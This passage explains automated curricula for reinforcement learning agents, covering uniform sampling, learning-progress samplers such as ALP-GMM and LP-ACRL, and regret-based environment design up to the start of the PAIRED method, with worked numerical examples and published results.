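# Automated curricula at the edge of an agent's ability in open-ended reinforcement learning

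## What is a curriculum at the frontier of ability, and what is it meant to improve on?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more of the rewards it gets for doing well. An automated curriculum is a procedure that chooses which tasks the agent practises and revises its choices as the agent improves. Researchers call the agent the student and the procedure the teacher, although the teacher is often only a few lines of code that rank tasks by a number. A curriculum at the frontier of ability favours tasks that the student solves sometimes but not reliably, or is just beginning to solve. It is meant to improve on random practice, in which every task is equally likely to come up, even if it is trivial for the student or far beyond its ability.

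### The reinforcement learning behind it

A robot in a maze receives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the robot gets out or runs out of time. The *return* is the total reward over the episode. Later rewards usually count for somewhat less, but the examples here ignore that discount. The *value function* gives the expected return from each position under the policy, so a value of 0.6 at a junction means the robot gets out from there about six times in ten. The *temporal-difference error* is the reward from one step plus the estimated value of the new position, minus the estimated value of the old one. If the estimate goes from 0.6 to 0.8 on a step without reward, the error is +0.2. The *advantage* of an action is how much more return it brings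 than the policy's average from the same position. *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO) is a widely used training algorithm that makes actions with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how much a large policy change in any one update can improve the training objective. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) gives the formal definitions.

### Where millions of levels come from

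A task can be anything the agent might have to do. A level is a task given as one configuration of an environment, such as one maze layout. In procedural generation, a program builds each level from a random number, so nobody has to draw it by hand. The Procgen Benchmark, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, consists of sixteen small video games whose levels are generated this way. The layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear are all random, so each game has a nearly endless supply of levels. Robotics simulators often use a list of numbers instead. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, describe the ground under a simulated four-legged robot with eight numbers between 0 and 1, which set properties such as slope, stair height and gap width.

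Agents need to train on many levels to do well on new ones. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels and tested them on levels kept out of training. Agents with small training sets did well in training but badly in the test, and it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In a variant where the levels always came in the same order, the agents became competent on the first several but learned almost nothing about the game in general.

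A task space is open-ended when it is too large to cover and has no final task that would complete training. XLand 2.0, a 3D world from the AI company DeepMind, comes close enough for practical purposes. Its tasks combine a terrain, a goal, a set of objects and rules for what happens when certain objects meet. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) puts the number of possible tasks at over 10^40. But size alone doesn't make a task space interesting. Jiang points out that the set of all real numbers is also endless, and that most people would find it a dull example. Jiang suggests tying the supply of new tasks to what the agent can almost do, which gives "new" a practical meaning.

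### Uniform sampling, the default

Given a level generator, the obvious way to train is to draw levels at random, regardless of the agent's ability. This is uniform sampling, and it is called domain randomisation when the things drawn are parameters of an environment. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) gave an early and influential example in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, which used neither a curriculum nor reinforcement learning. They trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it then located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. They hoped that, with enough variety in the simulator, the real world would look like one more variation.

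Uniform sampling is the baseline for every method that follows. It adds no overhead, because no one has to measure the student. Decision theory also offers a reason to use it, since someone who has no idea which levels will come up later may as well treat them as equally likely. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes it in the same mathematical framework as more sophisticated teachers, as a teacher that gives every level the same score.

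A varied mix of training levels may itself contain a curriculum. In many Procgen games, past a certain point, adding more training levels improved agents' performance on those levels, whereas in supervised learning more training data usually lowers training performance. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum in the mix of levels. Levels vary greatly in difficulty, and what an agent learns on the easy ones presumably carries over to the rest.

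The weakness of random sampling is that the task generator determines which tasks are common, and its distribution is arbitrary. In Jiang's car-racing experiments, randomly generated tracks had few sharp turns, so an agent that needed to practice them seldom could. XLand's task space is so large that the Adaptive Agents Team expected most randomly drawn tasks to be too hard or too easy to teach their agent anything.

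### A thousand levels

Suppose a student partway through training on 1,000 levels has mastered 700, never solves 250, and solves the remaining 50 about half the time. It is rewarded only for success. Over 10,000 episodes, uniform sampling allocates about 7,000 to the mastered levels, 2,500 to the levels it never solves, and 500, or 5%, to the 50 in between.

The 2,500 failures are close to a dead loss, and the reason is in the arithmetic of the update. In REINFORCE, the simplest of the methods that adjust a policy directly, one episode pushes the policy in the direction

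ĝ = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Gₜ

where ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change that would make the action taken at step t more likely, and Gₜ is the return from that step onward. If the student never succeeds, every Gₜ is zero and so is the sum. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, studied this in simulated auctions, where a program that always bids too low wins nothing and pays nothing. They also considered the usual refinement, which subtracts a learned estimate of the expected return. The updates are then no longer exactly zero, but they fluctuate or cancel and give the policy no consistent direction out of failure.

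The same difficulty arises in training language models. A common method is to sample a group of answers to one problem and reward each according to how it compares with the others. When every answer fails, the comparison favors none of them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) documents a run on a task the model could not do at all, in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 training steps and the model learned nothing.

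Levels the agent has mastered also teach it little. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) shows that, with pass/fail rewards, the size of the update scales with the standard deviation of the rewards. This is 0.5 on a problem the model solves half the time, about 0.1 on one it solves 99% of the time, and zero on one it always solves. In *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for a very simple learner facing unrelated two-choice tasks. The learner's expected progress from practising a task is zero if it never succeeds at the task or already succeeds as often as possible.

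All of this depends on rewarding the student only for success. If the maze robot were also rewarded for getting nearer to the exit, some failures would earn more reward than others, and the student could learn from the difference.

So roughly 9,500 of the 10,000 episodes teach the student next to nothing, and a teacher that sent all of them to the 50 useful levels would give those levels twenty times the practice. A real teacher will fall well short of that ceiling because it has to use episodes to find the useful levels, which change as the student learns. A student that never revisits the 700 may get worse at them. Some of the 250 may be impossible, and practice on the 50 helps with the others only if the skill carries over. The ceiling also depends heavily on the proportions, which are invented. With 500 levels at the frontier instead of 50, it drops from twentyfold to twofold. Frontier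 curricula should therefore help most where useful tasks are rare, and little where someone has already tuned the generator to suit the student.

### Faster, better on average, or better where it is hard

People want different things from a curriculum, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

The most modest aim of a curriculum is to reach a given standard with less practice. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, call the corresponding measure "time to threshold" and ask whether it should include time spent on preparatory tasks. A curriculum can look very fast if its learning curve starts only after that preparation. The same question applies to the episodes used to score tasks. Gilewicz and colleagues count these episodes toward each method's budget, but they exclude the second agent that one group of methods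 trains alongside the student, so those methods simulate twice as much as the others.

A second possible aim is a higher average over all tasks at the end of training. This is a stronger claim than faster learning, because uniform sampling may catch up if it runs long enough. The choice of tasks to average also matters. Tzannetos and colleagues aim for uniform performance across a fixed pool, whereas some of the methods they compare against were built for a chosen target, such as a cluster of hard tasks.

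Another measure is performance on the hardest tasks, or on tasks unlike any in training. An average can hide failures on these, since a student that solves 95% of levels may fail every time on the other 5%. Gilewicz and colleagues therefore report the success rate on the worst quarter of levels separately, along with results on seven types of terrain that no method trained on. The rankings depend on which tasks are used for testing. On Barkour, one of their five robots, a curriculum favouring levels that the student solves about half the time reached only 31% success on mild random levels, against 60% for the best method. On the held-out terrain it had the highest score of all fourteen methods, 45%, though its lead over the runner-up was within the noise. On three of the five robots, the method that led on random levels did not lead on held-out terrain.

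### Adapting is more than starting easy

The oldest curricula in machine learning ran from easy to hard in an order fixed beforehand. *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to a 1985 experiment by Selfridge and colleagues, in which a program learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, starting with long, light poles and moving to shorter, heavier ones. A fixed order works when difficulty has one obvious dimension. For a robot on rough ground, it is much less clear whether a steep slope should come before a wide gap. A fixed schedule also moves on at the same pace whether or not the student has kept up. An adaptive curriculum adjusts to the student's results, and Portelas and colleagues include this adaptation in their definition of the field.

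The two are easy to confuse in experiments, because adaptive curricula often begin with easy levels too, and the easy levels may be doing the work. Gilewicz and colleagues ran controls for this. Their adaptive terrain curriculum raises the difficulty when at least half of a batch of simulated robots succeed and lowers it when they fall well short of the distance they should have covered. One control trains on levels shrunk to a tenth of full difficulty and never adapts; another draws a random difficulty for every level. These are the success rates for Go1, a commercial robot made by Unitree:

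| Training levels | Mild random levels | Held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, full difficulty | 34.9% | 30.2% |
| Always easy | 61.6% | 38.6% |
| Random difficulty | 61.2% | 42.5% |
| Adaptive terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% |

On mild levels, adaptation has no detectable benefit. The test levels there are at a quarter of full difficulty, which suits a student trained on easy terrain. On held-out terrain, the adaptive curriculum beats full-difficulty uniform sampling by 15.6 points, but the random-difficulty control gains 12.3 of those points without using any information about the student. Adaptation itself therefore accounts for about three points. Without this control, the whole gain would have appeared to come from adaptation. These results cover only one robot and one training algorithm.

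### From child psychology to a score

Researchers usually trace the idea of a frontier to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, whom both Tzannetos and colleagues and the Adaptive Agents Team cite. His "zone of proximal development" is the distance between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with an adult's guidance or with more capable peers, according to the definition reproduced in New Learning Online's *Vygotsky on the Zone of Proximal Development*. Reinforcement learning researchers borrow the idea loosely. They have kept the focus on tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy, but have mostly dropped the helper, who was essential to Vygotsky's definition.

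Work on artificial curiosity is more closely related to automated curricula. According to the survey by Portelas and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that a learning program could organise its own exploration to improve its model of the world. In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, a co-author of the survey, and his colleagues in developmental robotics proposed that robots could use learning progress to guide their own development. Jiang sees automated curricula as the same kind of search, except that a teacher looks for informative environments, whereas a curious agent looks for informative places within one.

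To choose tasks, a teacher needs a score function that rates how useful each task is for training now. Most score functions belong to one of three families. Learning progress is the recent change in the student's performance on a task. Regret is the gap between the best return achievable on a task and the student's current return. Solve-rate variance, better known as learnability, is highest for tasks that the student solves half the time.

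Learning progress, learnability and regret are all at or near zero on the 700 mastered levels in the example. Learning progress and learnability are also zero on the 250 levels that the student never solves. Regret on those levels is at its maximum if the level has a solution and zero if it has none, but a teacher generally can't tell which levels are solvable without already knowing the best possible policy.

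## How do samplers that follow learning progress work?

Samplers that follow learning progress give the most practice to the tasks on which the student's performance is changing fastest. Ideally a teacher would know how much the student will improve on a task if it practises that task next. Nobody can measure this in advance, so most methods assume that recent improvement will continue. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, write the assumption as

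P(t+k) − P(t) ≈ P(t) − P(t−k)

where P(t) is the student's solve rate on the task after t episodes of training, and k is the gap between measurements.

Tracking changes in the solve rate is better than looking for a middling solve rate at avoiding tasks the student can no longer improve at. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga et al., 2021) gives an example from Minecraft, where the student can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If 20% of episodes start there, the solve rate can never exceed 20%. Once the student reaches that limit, learnability, p(1−p), stays at 0.16, not far below its maximum of 0.25, so a teacher using that score would keep assigning the task. Learning progress, however, falls to zero once the solve rate stops rising.

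### The slope of recent scores

Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, treat the teacher as a learner with its own rewards. Each time the student practises a task, the teacher's reward is the student's new score minus its previous score on that task. When these rewards are added up over a training run, the intermediate scores cancel, so the teacher's total reward is the sum of the student's final scores on all tasks minus the sum of its first scores. A teacher that maximizes its total reward therefore also produces the student with the highest average final score across tasks.

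Finding the best teacher in this sense would mean training many students from scratch. Matiisen and colleagues wanted to train only one, so they borrowed simple rules from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to work out which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. Here the tasks are the machines, and the payouts drift as the student learns. The teacher keeps a running estimate Q of the progress on each task and updates it after every visit:

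Q ← αr + (1−α)Q

where r is the latest change in score and α, 0.1 in their experiments on addition, sets how quickly old evidence fades. It then usually picks the task with the largest estimate and occasionally picks one at random.

A single change in score is a poor guide to the trend, so three of their four algorithms use several scores or changes. One has the student practise the chosen task several times in a row, fits a straight line to the scores, and uses its slope as r. That wastes practice when the student isn't improving, so another fits the line to the task's last few scores, whenever they were collected. The third stores recent changes in score for each task, draws one at random for each, and assigns the task with the largest draw. It needs no separate setting for exploration, because a task whose recent changes vary will sometimes produce a large draw.

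All four rank tasks by the absolute value of the estimate, so that a fall in performance counts as much as a rise. They do this because training on one task changes the network that performs the others, so the student can forget skills while it practises something else. A teacher that ranked tasks by signed progress would put a decaying task last, below tasks the student has never managed. Ranking by absolute value brings the decaying task back into practice. Matiisen and colleagues found that using the absolute value improved almost all their algorithms.

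They tested the idea on two problems, with three runs of each. In the first, which was not reinforcement learning, a network learned from worked examples to add decimal numbers of up to nine digits. When a task was defined by a single maximum length for both numbers, the versions using absolute values beat both uniform sampling and the best published hand-made curriculum. When the two lengths varied separately, uniform sampling was competitive and the hand-made curriculum was hard to beat. The second problem was a Minecraft maze with five stages, from a single room up to four rooms separated by lava and walls. A student trained only on the last stage learned nothing. The automatic curriculum was about ten times faster than training on a uniform mix of stages, and it matched a carefully tuned manual schedule. But the researchers occasionally discarded failed maze runs, so the result shows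 how fast successful runs were, not how often training succeeds.

### Tasks described by continuous numbers

A separate record for each task is no use if the student never sees the same task twice. This is the usual situation when a generator builds levels from continuous parameters, such as the height and spacing of obstacles. ALP-GMM, a sampler that Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, introduced, gets round this by comparing each level with its nearest neighbour. After an episode with return r_new, the teacher searches the whole training history for the level with the most similar parameters, looks up its return r_old, and computes

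ALP = |r_new − r_old|

ALP stands for absolute learning progress. The teacher fits a Gaussian mixture model, a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds, to the 250 most recent levels and their ALP scores. It tries between two and ten clouds and keeps the number that best balances accuracy against complexity. To choose the next level, it picks a cloud with probability proportional to the cloud's average ALP and draws parameters from it. For one level in five, it instead draws from the whole parameter space. The teacher refits the model at regular intervals so that the clouds reflect where the student is currently progressing. In one run, sampling shifted toward low, widely spaced stumps after 1,500 episodes, when the student began to make progress on them, and had moved to harder levels by 15,000 episodes.

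The student in that run was a simulated two-legged walker crossing a track of stumps. Portelas and colleagues trained 32 students with each teacher and tested them on 50 kinds of track spread evenly over the parameter space. After 20 million steps, students taught by ALP-GMM had mastered 39.6% of the tracks on average, against 18.2% for uniform sampling. Raising the maximum stump height from 3 to 5 added many impossible tracks to the training set, and the averages fell to 34.3% for ALP-GMM and 12.6% for uniform sampling.

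The advantage depended on the student's body. A large four-legged walker mastered nearly every stump track under either teacher, since it could manage almost any random track. A walker with short legs found most tracks impossible, and with ALP-GMM it mastered only 14.9% of them. Uniform sampling did worse, but a hand-made curriculum that began in the easiest region exceeded 20%. On a harder course with twelve parameters, two of which only changed the colour of the ground, ALP-GMM reached 80% and the hand-made curriculum 68%. The hand-made curriculum moved a window from easy tracks to hard ones and never moved it back, and Portelas and colleagues think its final results were weak because the student forgot the easier tracks.

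### Two moving averages

Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI used a fixed list of tasks and estimated progress from all past results, with more weight on recent ones. Their teacher keeps two moving averages of the solve rate for each task. The fast average moves a small fraction of the way toward each new measurement. The slow average moves the same fraction of the way toward the fast one, so it lags. Learning progress is the gap between them. If the solve rate climbs at a constant pace, the gap settles at roughly that pace multiplied by the averaging time. When the solve rate levels off, the gap closes.

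They also wanted to favour tasks the student rarely solves. Their aim was to learn as many tasks as possible, so they cared more about getting from almost never to 5% than from 95% to near-perfection. Before taking the difference, the teacher passes both averages through the function

f(p) = (1−θ)p / (p + θ(1−2p)), with θ = 0.1

which stretches the scale near zero and compresses it near one. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 becomes a change of 0.19, about eight times as much as a rise from 0.6 to 0.7. Tasks with no progress still score zero. The adjustment also makes up for some of the delay in the moving averages, because it gives a task its highest weight when the student has only just begun to solve it.

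Four tasks show the effect. The shares in the table are each task's score divided by the total.

| Task | Fast average | Slow average | Absolute change | Share | Reweighted change | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being learned | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 60% | 0.208 | 83% |
| Steady | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Being forgotten | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 40% | 0.042 | 17% |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

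If only rises counted, the task being learned would get all the practice. With absolute changes, the task being forgotten accounts for 0.2 of the total change of 0.5, so it gets 40% of the practice. Reweighting cuts that share to 17%, because the student still solves the task more than half the time. The steady task gets no practice, although the student fails it half the time. This is the right choice if the failures are due to luck, as with the jungle planks, but not if the student is only temporarily stuck.

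Practical samplers give every task some chance of being practiced, because they couldn't detect a change on a task they never sampled. The Minecraft teacher converts each score to a number of standard deviations above or below the average, then applies an S-shaped curve that rises most steeply near the top tenth of a normal distribution. The curve flattens for very high scores, which keeps one or two tasks from taking nearly all the practice. With a standard logistic curve, the four tasks above would get about 59%, 12%, 18% and 12% of practice. On a long list of tasks, practice is much more concentrated, and the aim is to put most of it on the top 10 or 20%.

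### What the Minecraft student learned

The student in this study had five minutes of play to collect an assigned item, one of 107 ranging from dirt to diamond tools. Many items require others first. Iron tools, for example, require a stone pickaxe. Kanitscheider and colleagues counted an item as learned once its solve rate passed 5%.

| Training method | Items learned, out of 107 |
|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 17 |
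| Uniform sampling, fixed exploration bonus | 43 |
| Uniform sampling, adaptive exploration bonus | about 70 |
| Rises only, adaptive exploration bonus | 79, with repeated collapses |
| Rises and falls, adaptive exploration bonus | 82 |

The exploration bonus was a small extra reward for picking up any item on the list, whatever the current task. In the adaptive version, items stopped earning the bonus once the student could collect them on request more than 10% of the time. The fair comparison for learning progress is 82 against 70, because the jump from 17 to 82 is mostly due to the bonus. The adaptive bonus is also a kind of curriculum, since it follows the student's solve rates, so the training that reached 70 was already adapting to the student. Each figure comes from a single run, because one run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, though the researchers report that runs varied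 little.

Taking the absolute value of learning progress makes the teacher assign more practice on skills the student is forgetting. The version that counted only rises in solve rate went through cycles of forgetting. For example, if the student gets slightly better at collecting saplings, which grow on the surface, the teacher assigns saplings more often. The student then spends more time above ground and improves at other surface items, so the teacher assigns those more often too. Meanwhile the student forgets how to mine, but the teacher doesn't assign more mining because it counts only rises. The number of items learned dropped sharply, then recovered after 1,000 to 2,000 training updates, once mining skills began to improve again. The version that also counted falls avoided these cycles with only occasional practice on old items.

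Later users of this sampler have had mixed results. Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024), in *Syllabus*, tuned it for the Procgen games and found it no better than uniform sampling. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, point out that it can end up sampling endless trivial variations on a task.

### Noise that looks like progress

The worked example treated the averages as exact, but a teacher has to estimate them from a limited number of episodes. Suppose the student consistently solves a task half the time, and the teacher compares its solve rate over ten recent episodes with its solve rate over ten earlier ones. Each estimate has a variance of p(1−p)/n = 0.25/10 = 0.025. The variance of the difference is twice that, 0.05, so its standard deviation is about 0.22. In about half of such comparisons, the solve rate will appear to have changed by 0.2 or more, which is as much as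 it really changed for the task being forgotten in the worked example. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.05 would take 200 episodes per estimate, or 200,000 episodes for each round of estimates on a thousand levels.

Taking the absolute value makes this worse. Over many comparisons, signed errors cancel out, but absolute errors are never negative and average about 0.18 in this example. Averaging over similar levels, as ALP-GMM does, makes that figure less variable but doesn't bring it to zero. The noise also varies by task, with a standard deviation of √(2p(1−p)/n), which is zero for impossible tasks and largest for tasks the student solves half the time. With few episodes, a sampler meant to follow absolute learning progress will therefore partly follow learnability instead. The jungle planks, at a steady 20%, would appear to change by about 0.18, so the sampler would keep assigning them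 some practice that is no longer needed.

Waiting longer between measurements helps up to a point. Kanitscheider and colleagues worked out the expected squared error of an estimated slope as approximately

2σ²/(nΔt²) + ¼(μ″)²Δt²

where σ² is the variance of a single result, n the number of episodes in each measurement, Δt the time between measurements, and μ″ the curvature of the true learning curve. The first term is noise, which shrinks as the gap widens. The second is the error from drawing a straight line across a curve, which grows. The best gap is (8σ²/(n(μ″)²))^¼. Because of the fourth root, it takes sixteen times as many episodes per measurement to halve the best gap, so a teacher can't react to changes much faster just by testing somewhat more. In Minecraft the researchers set the averaging time to 1,250 training updates, in runs of about 50,000.

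### Dropping the absolute value on a walking robot

A recent sampler for legged robots goes back to signed progress. In LP-ACRL, which Li, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, developed for the four-legged robot ANYmal D, progress on a task is the change in average return between two consecutive evaluations. The share of practice for task i is

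exp(LPᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(LPⱼ/β)

where β, the temperature, controls how strongly the sampler favours the leaders. Every task keeps some chance of selection, but one that is getting worse falls below one that is standing still. Applied to the changes in the four-task example with a temperature of 0.1, the formula gives 90% to the task being learned, 4.5% each to the steady and impossible tasks, and 0.6% to the task being forgotten.

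Li and colleagues tested LP-ACRL in simulation on 600 tasks, made by combining five ranges of forward speed, six of turning speed, five types of terrain and four grades of difficulty. These tasks have no obvious order of difficulty. A task counted as solved if the robot stayed up for more than 900 steps and kept its errors in forward and turning speed under 30%. LP-ACRL reached an 80% success rate within 1,500 training iterations, while most of the other methods had not reached it after 3,000. The other methods included uniform sampling, a hand-made schedule, absolute learning progress, and a method that ranks tasks by errors in the student's value estimates. Li and colleagues also report higher returns for LP-ACRL, but they measured returns only on the tasks that LP-ACRL had solved by the end, which biases that comparison in its favour. After further training to cope with noisy sensors,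 the real robot crossed stairs, slopes and gravel at up to 2.5 metres per second.

Absolute learning progress did poorly, which Li and colleagues attribute to fluctuating returns. Early in training, returns on hard tasks rose and fell, which drew practice away from the easy tasks where the robot could have improved. Later, the sampler favored easy tasks whose returns were oscillating. This fits the noise calculation for a score based on just two evaluations. Their absolute version lacked ALP-GMM's mixture model and long history, so the experiment tests the use of the absolute value rather than ALP-GMM itself.

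The Minecraft and ANYmal results conflict on whether drops in performance should count as learning progress, but differences between the two settings could explain this. In Minecraft, surface and underground tasks compete for the student's time, so the student gets worse at the tasks it neglects, and long averaging filters out much of the noise. A robot that practises fast walking on slopes probably also maintains most of the skills it needs for slow walking on gravel. Using the absolute value of learning progress seems worthwhile where forgetting is severe and the estimates are good, though neither study varied those two conditions separately.

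### Tasks on which progress has not begun

Keeping the estimates up to date is hard when there are many tasks. Testing each of 25,000 tasks just once takes 25,000 episodes, and recording results only when a task comes up during training misses any improvement that carries over from related tasks. Gaven and colleagues addressed this for a student that is a small language model playing a text game about growing plants and animals. They trained a second copy of the model to predict the student's solve rate from the wording of a task and the objects available. They then estimated learning progress as the absolute difference between the predictor's current prediction and an earlier saved version's. What the predictor learns about one task carries over to similar ones, including tasks the student has never tried.

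Of the 25,000 tasks in the experiment, 80% were impossible and only 0.1% involved growing carnivores, the hardest kind. Over 500,000 episodes and eight runs, this method was the only one without expert help to reach a 90% solve rate in every category. Uniform sampling and keeping a separate record for each task did not reach it. A sampler given the correct categories by the researchers, including one for all the impossible tasks, learned even faster.

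Better estimates of learning progress don't help when the student isn't progressing on any task. In one test, the student had mastered the two easiest categories and had not started on the others, so progress was zero everywhere and every way of measuring it was equivalent. A task that the student would learn after fifty more attempts then has the same score as one with no solution. Samplers rely on random draws to get past this point. But if one draw in five is random, a particular task out of 25,000 is drawn at random only about once in 125,000 episodes. A student that succeeds at the task once in a hundred tries would need a hundred of these draws, on average, to succeed for the first time.

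Random draws also don't account for which easy tasks lead to hard ones. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) shows that always picking the task with the most expected progress is optimal if three conditions hold: all tasks matter equally, practising one has no immediate effect on the others, and practising it doesn't change how much the student can gain from later practice. A curriculum from easy to hard depends on at least one of the last two conditions not holding.

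One test used 256 tasks in Craftax, a game similar to Minecraft. When all tasks counted equally, absolute learning progress beat uniform sampling. A second test counted only one hard target task but left the rest available for practice. On three such targets (reaching a dungeon, gathering 64 pieces of wood and placing a furnace), absolute learning progress ended with average success rates of 2%, 0% and 0% over five runs. Another version used a language model's judgements, made before training, about which tasks help with which others and what the student should be able to do before attempting each one. It reached 44%, 17% and 79%. The comparison favoured this version, because with all the weight on the target, plain learning progress could not rank the other 255 tasks and sampled them uniformly. The judgements about which tasks help with others mattered most. Without them, no method succeeded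 at the wood or furnace tasks by the end of training.

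## Why choose tasks by regret, and what does the theory guarantee?

Unlike learning progress, regret distinguishes a solvable level that the student always fails from an impossible one. Researchers can also prove that, under certain conditions, a student that trains on its highest-regret levels ends up with the smallest possible worst-case regret.

### A game between student and teacher

Let U(π, θ) be the expected return of policy π on level θ, where θ lists everything about the level that the designer left open, such as the positions of the walls. Let U*(θ) be the highest expected return any policy can get on that level. The regret of π on θ is

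Regret(π, θ) = U*(θ) − U(π, θ)

Each level has its own best policy. Always turning left may be ideal in one maze and useless in another, so there may be no single policy with zero regret on every level.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, gave the general problem its name. In unsupervised environment design, a designer supplies a simulator with open settings, and a teacher fills them in to suit the student's current policy. If the teacher's payoff is regret, the result is a two-player game:

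min_π max_θ Regret(π, θ)

The student tries to make regret small, and the teacher looks for levels that make it large.

Dennis and colleagues also match teachers to old rules for making decisions under ignorance. Uniform sampling follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all possibilities as equally likely. Picking the levels with the lowest return follows Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which judges a policy by its worst outcome. Picking the levels with the highest regret follows Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule. The choice of teacher therefore determines what counts as a good policy, and these rules can rank policies differently.

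### Three levels and two policies

Suppose a generator produces easy levels 80% of the time, hard levels 10% of the time and impossible levels 10% of the time. Two candidate policies get these returns:

| | Easy | Hard | Impossible | Average return | Worst return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.8 |
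| Policy B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.4 |

Uniform averaging favours A, because hard levels are too rare for its failures there to matter much. Worst-case return can't separate the policies, since both score 0 on the impossible level. A teacher that minimises the student's return would also keep assigning the impossible level, and the student would learn nothing. Minimax regret favours B, because B's largest regret is 0.4, on the hard level, whereas A's is 0.8.

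A still ranks above B on average regret, 0.08 to 0.20, because average regret is the average best possible return, 0.90, minus the average return. B ranks higher only when the two are compared on their worst levels, and measuring by regret keeps the impossible level from being the worst.

Whether B is the better policy depends on where it will be used. A has the higher average return whenever easy levels are more than twice as common as hard ones. A is the better choice for someone who expects the 80/10/10 split to hold in use, while minimax regret makes sense for someone who thinks the split is an accident of how the generator works.

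Dennis and colleagues show that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds on every level where success is possible, provided two conditions hold. First, every outcome is a clear success or a clear failure, and the gap between the two is wider than the spread of scores within either. Second, at least one such policy exists. That policy's regret is smaller than the gap on every level, while a policy that fails even one solvable level has regret at least as large as the gap on that level, and therefore a higher maximum regret.

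These conditions don't cover policies that succeed only some of the time. In one of the paper's examples, a steady policy scores 75 on each of five levels, which counts as success. Five specialists each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth, and each fails a different level. Uniform averaging favours the specialists, which average 80, but minimax regret favours the steady policy because its worst regret is 25 and theirs is 100. However, a student that picks a specialist at random before each episode has an expected score of 80 on every level. Its worst regret is 20, lower than the steady policy's, although it fails a fifth of the time. A student can therefore have low regret and a good expected return without succeeding reliably.

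### What holds at equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Dennis and colleagues' main result is that the student's policy minimises worst-case regret at an equilibrium of the regret game. They derive this from the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, but a short direct argument also works.

Let π* be the student's policy at equilibrium, Λ* the teacher's distribution over levels, and v the largest regret π* has on any level. The teacher can't gain by switching levels, so the average regret of π* under Λ* is v. The student can't gain by switching policies either, so every other policy has an average regret of at least v under Λ*. A policy's largest regret is never below its average, so no policy has a smaller largest regret than π*.

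The three-level example has such an equilibrium if A and B are the only policies available. In this equilibrium, the student plays B and the teacher always assigns the hard level. If the teacher switched to another level, regret would drop from 0.4 to 0.2 or 0. If the student switched to A, regret would rise to 0.8.

The student can minimise regret without calculating it, by maximising its ordinary return on the teacher's levels, because the best possible return on a level doesn't depend on what the student does. The teacher does need to know the regret, which is much harder. *No Regrets* (2024) points out that calculating it exactly would require the optimal policy for every level, which is infeasible in complex settings.

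The theorem also assumes that the players have reached an equilibrium, but it doesn't prove that they will. Suppose a corridor ends in a junction, with the goal hidden on the left or the right, and the student can't turn back. If the student tends to go left, the teacher puts the goal on the right. The student then learns to go right, and the teacher moves the goal to the left. At equilibrium both would choose each side half the time, but players that keep reacting to each other's latest move may never settle there. Neural networks add another difficulty, because each update is a small step toward a better response, and the steps may end at a poor local optimum. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proves similar guarantees for other teachers, including a replay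 method called robust PLR, with the same caveat.

Even reaching the equilibrium may not be enough. At the junction, the student's regret stays at 0.5 however long it practises. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that a teacher that keeps choosing tasks with irreducible regret like this can stop the student from learning on other tasks.

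### PAIRED: a second student in place of the optimum

Dennis and colleagues replaced the unknown best return with the return of a second student. Their method, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), trains three neural networks together. The protagonist is the student they want to train. The antagonist is another student of the same design, and the generator builds the levels. In their maze experiments, one round of training went like this:

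1. The generator starts with an empty grid of 13 by 13 cells. It places the student's starting point, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks of wall, one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the finished maze several times.
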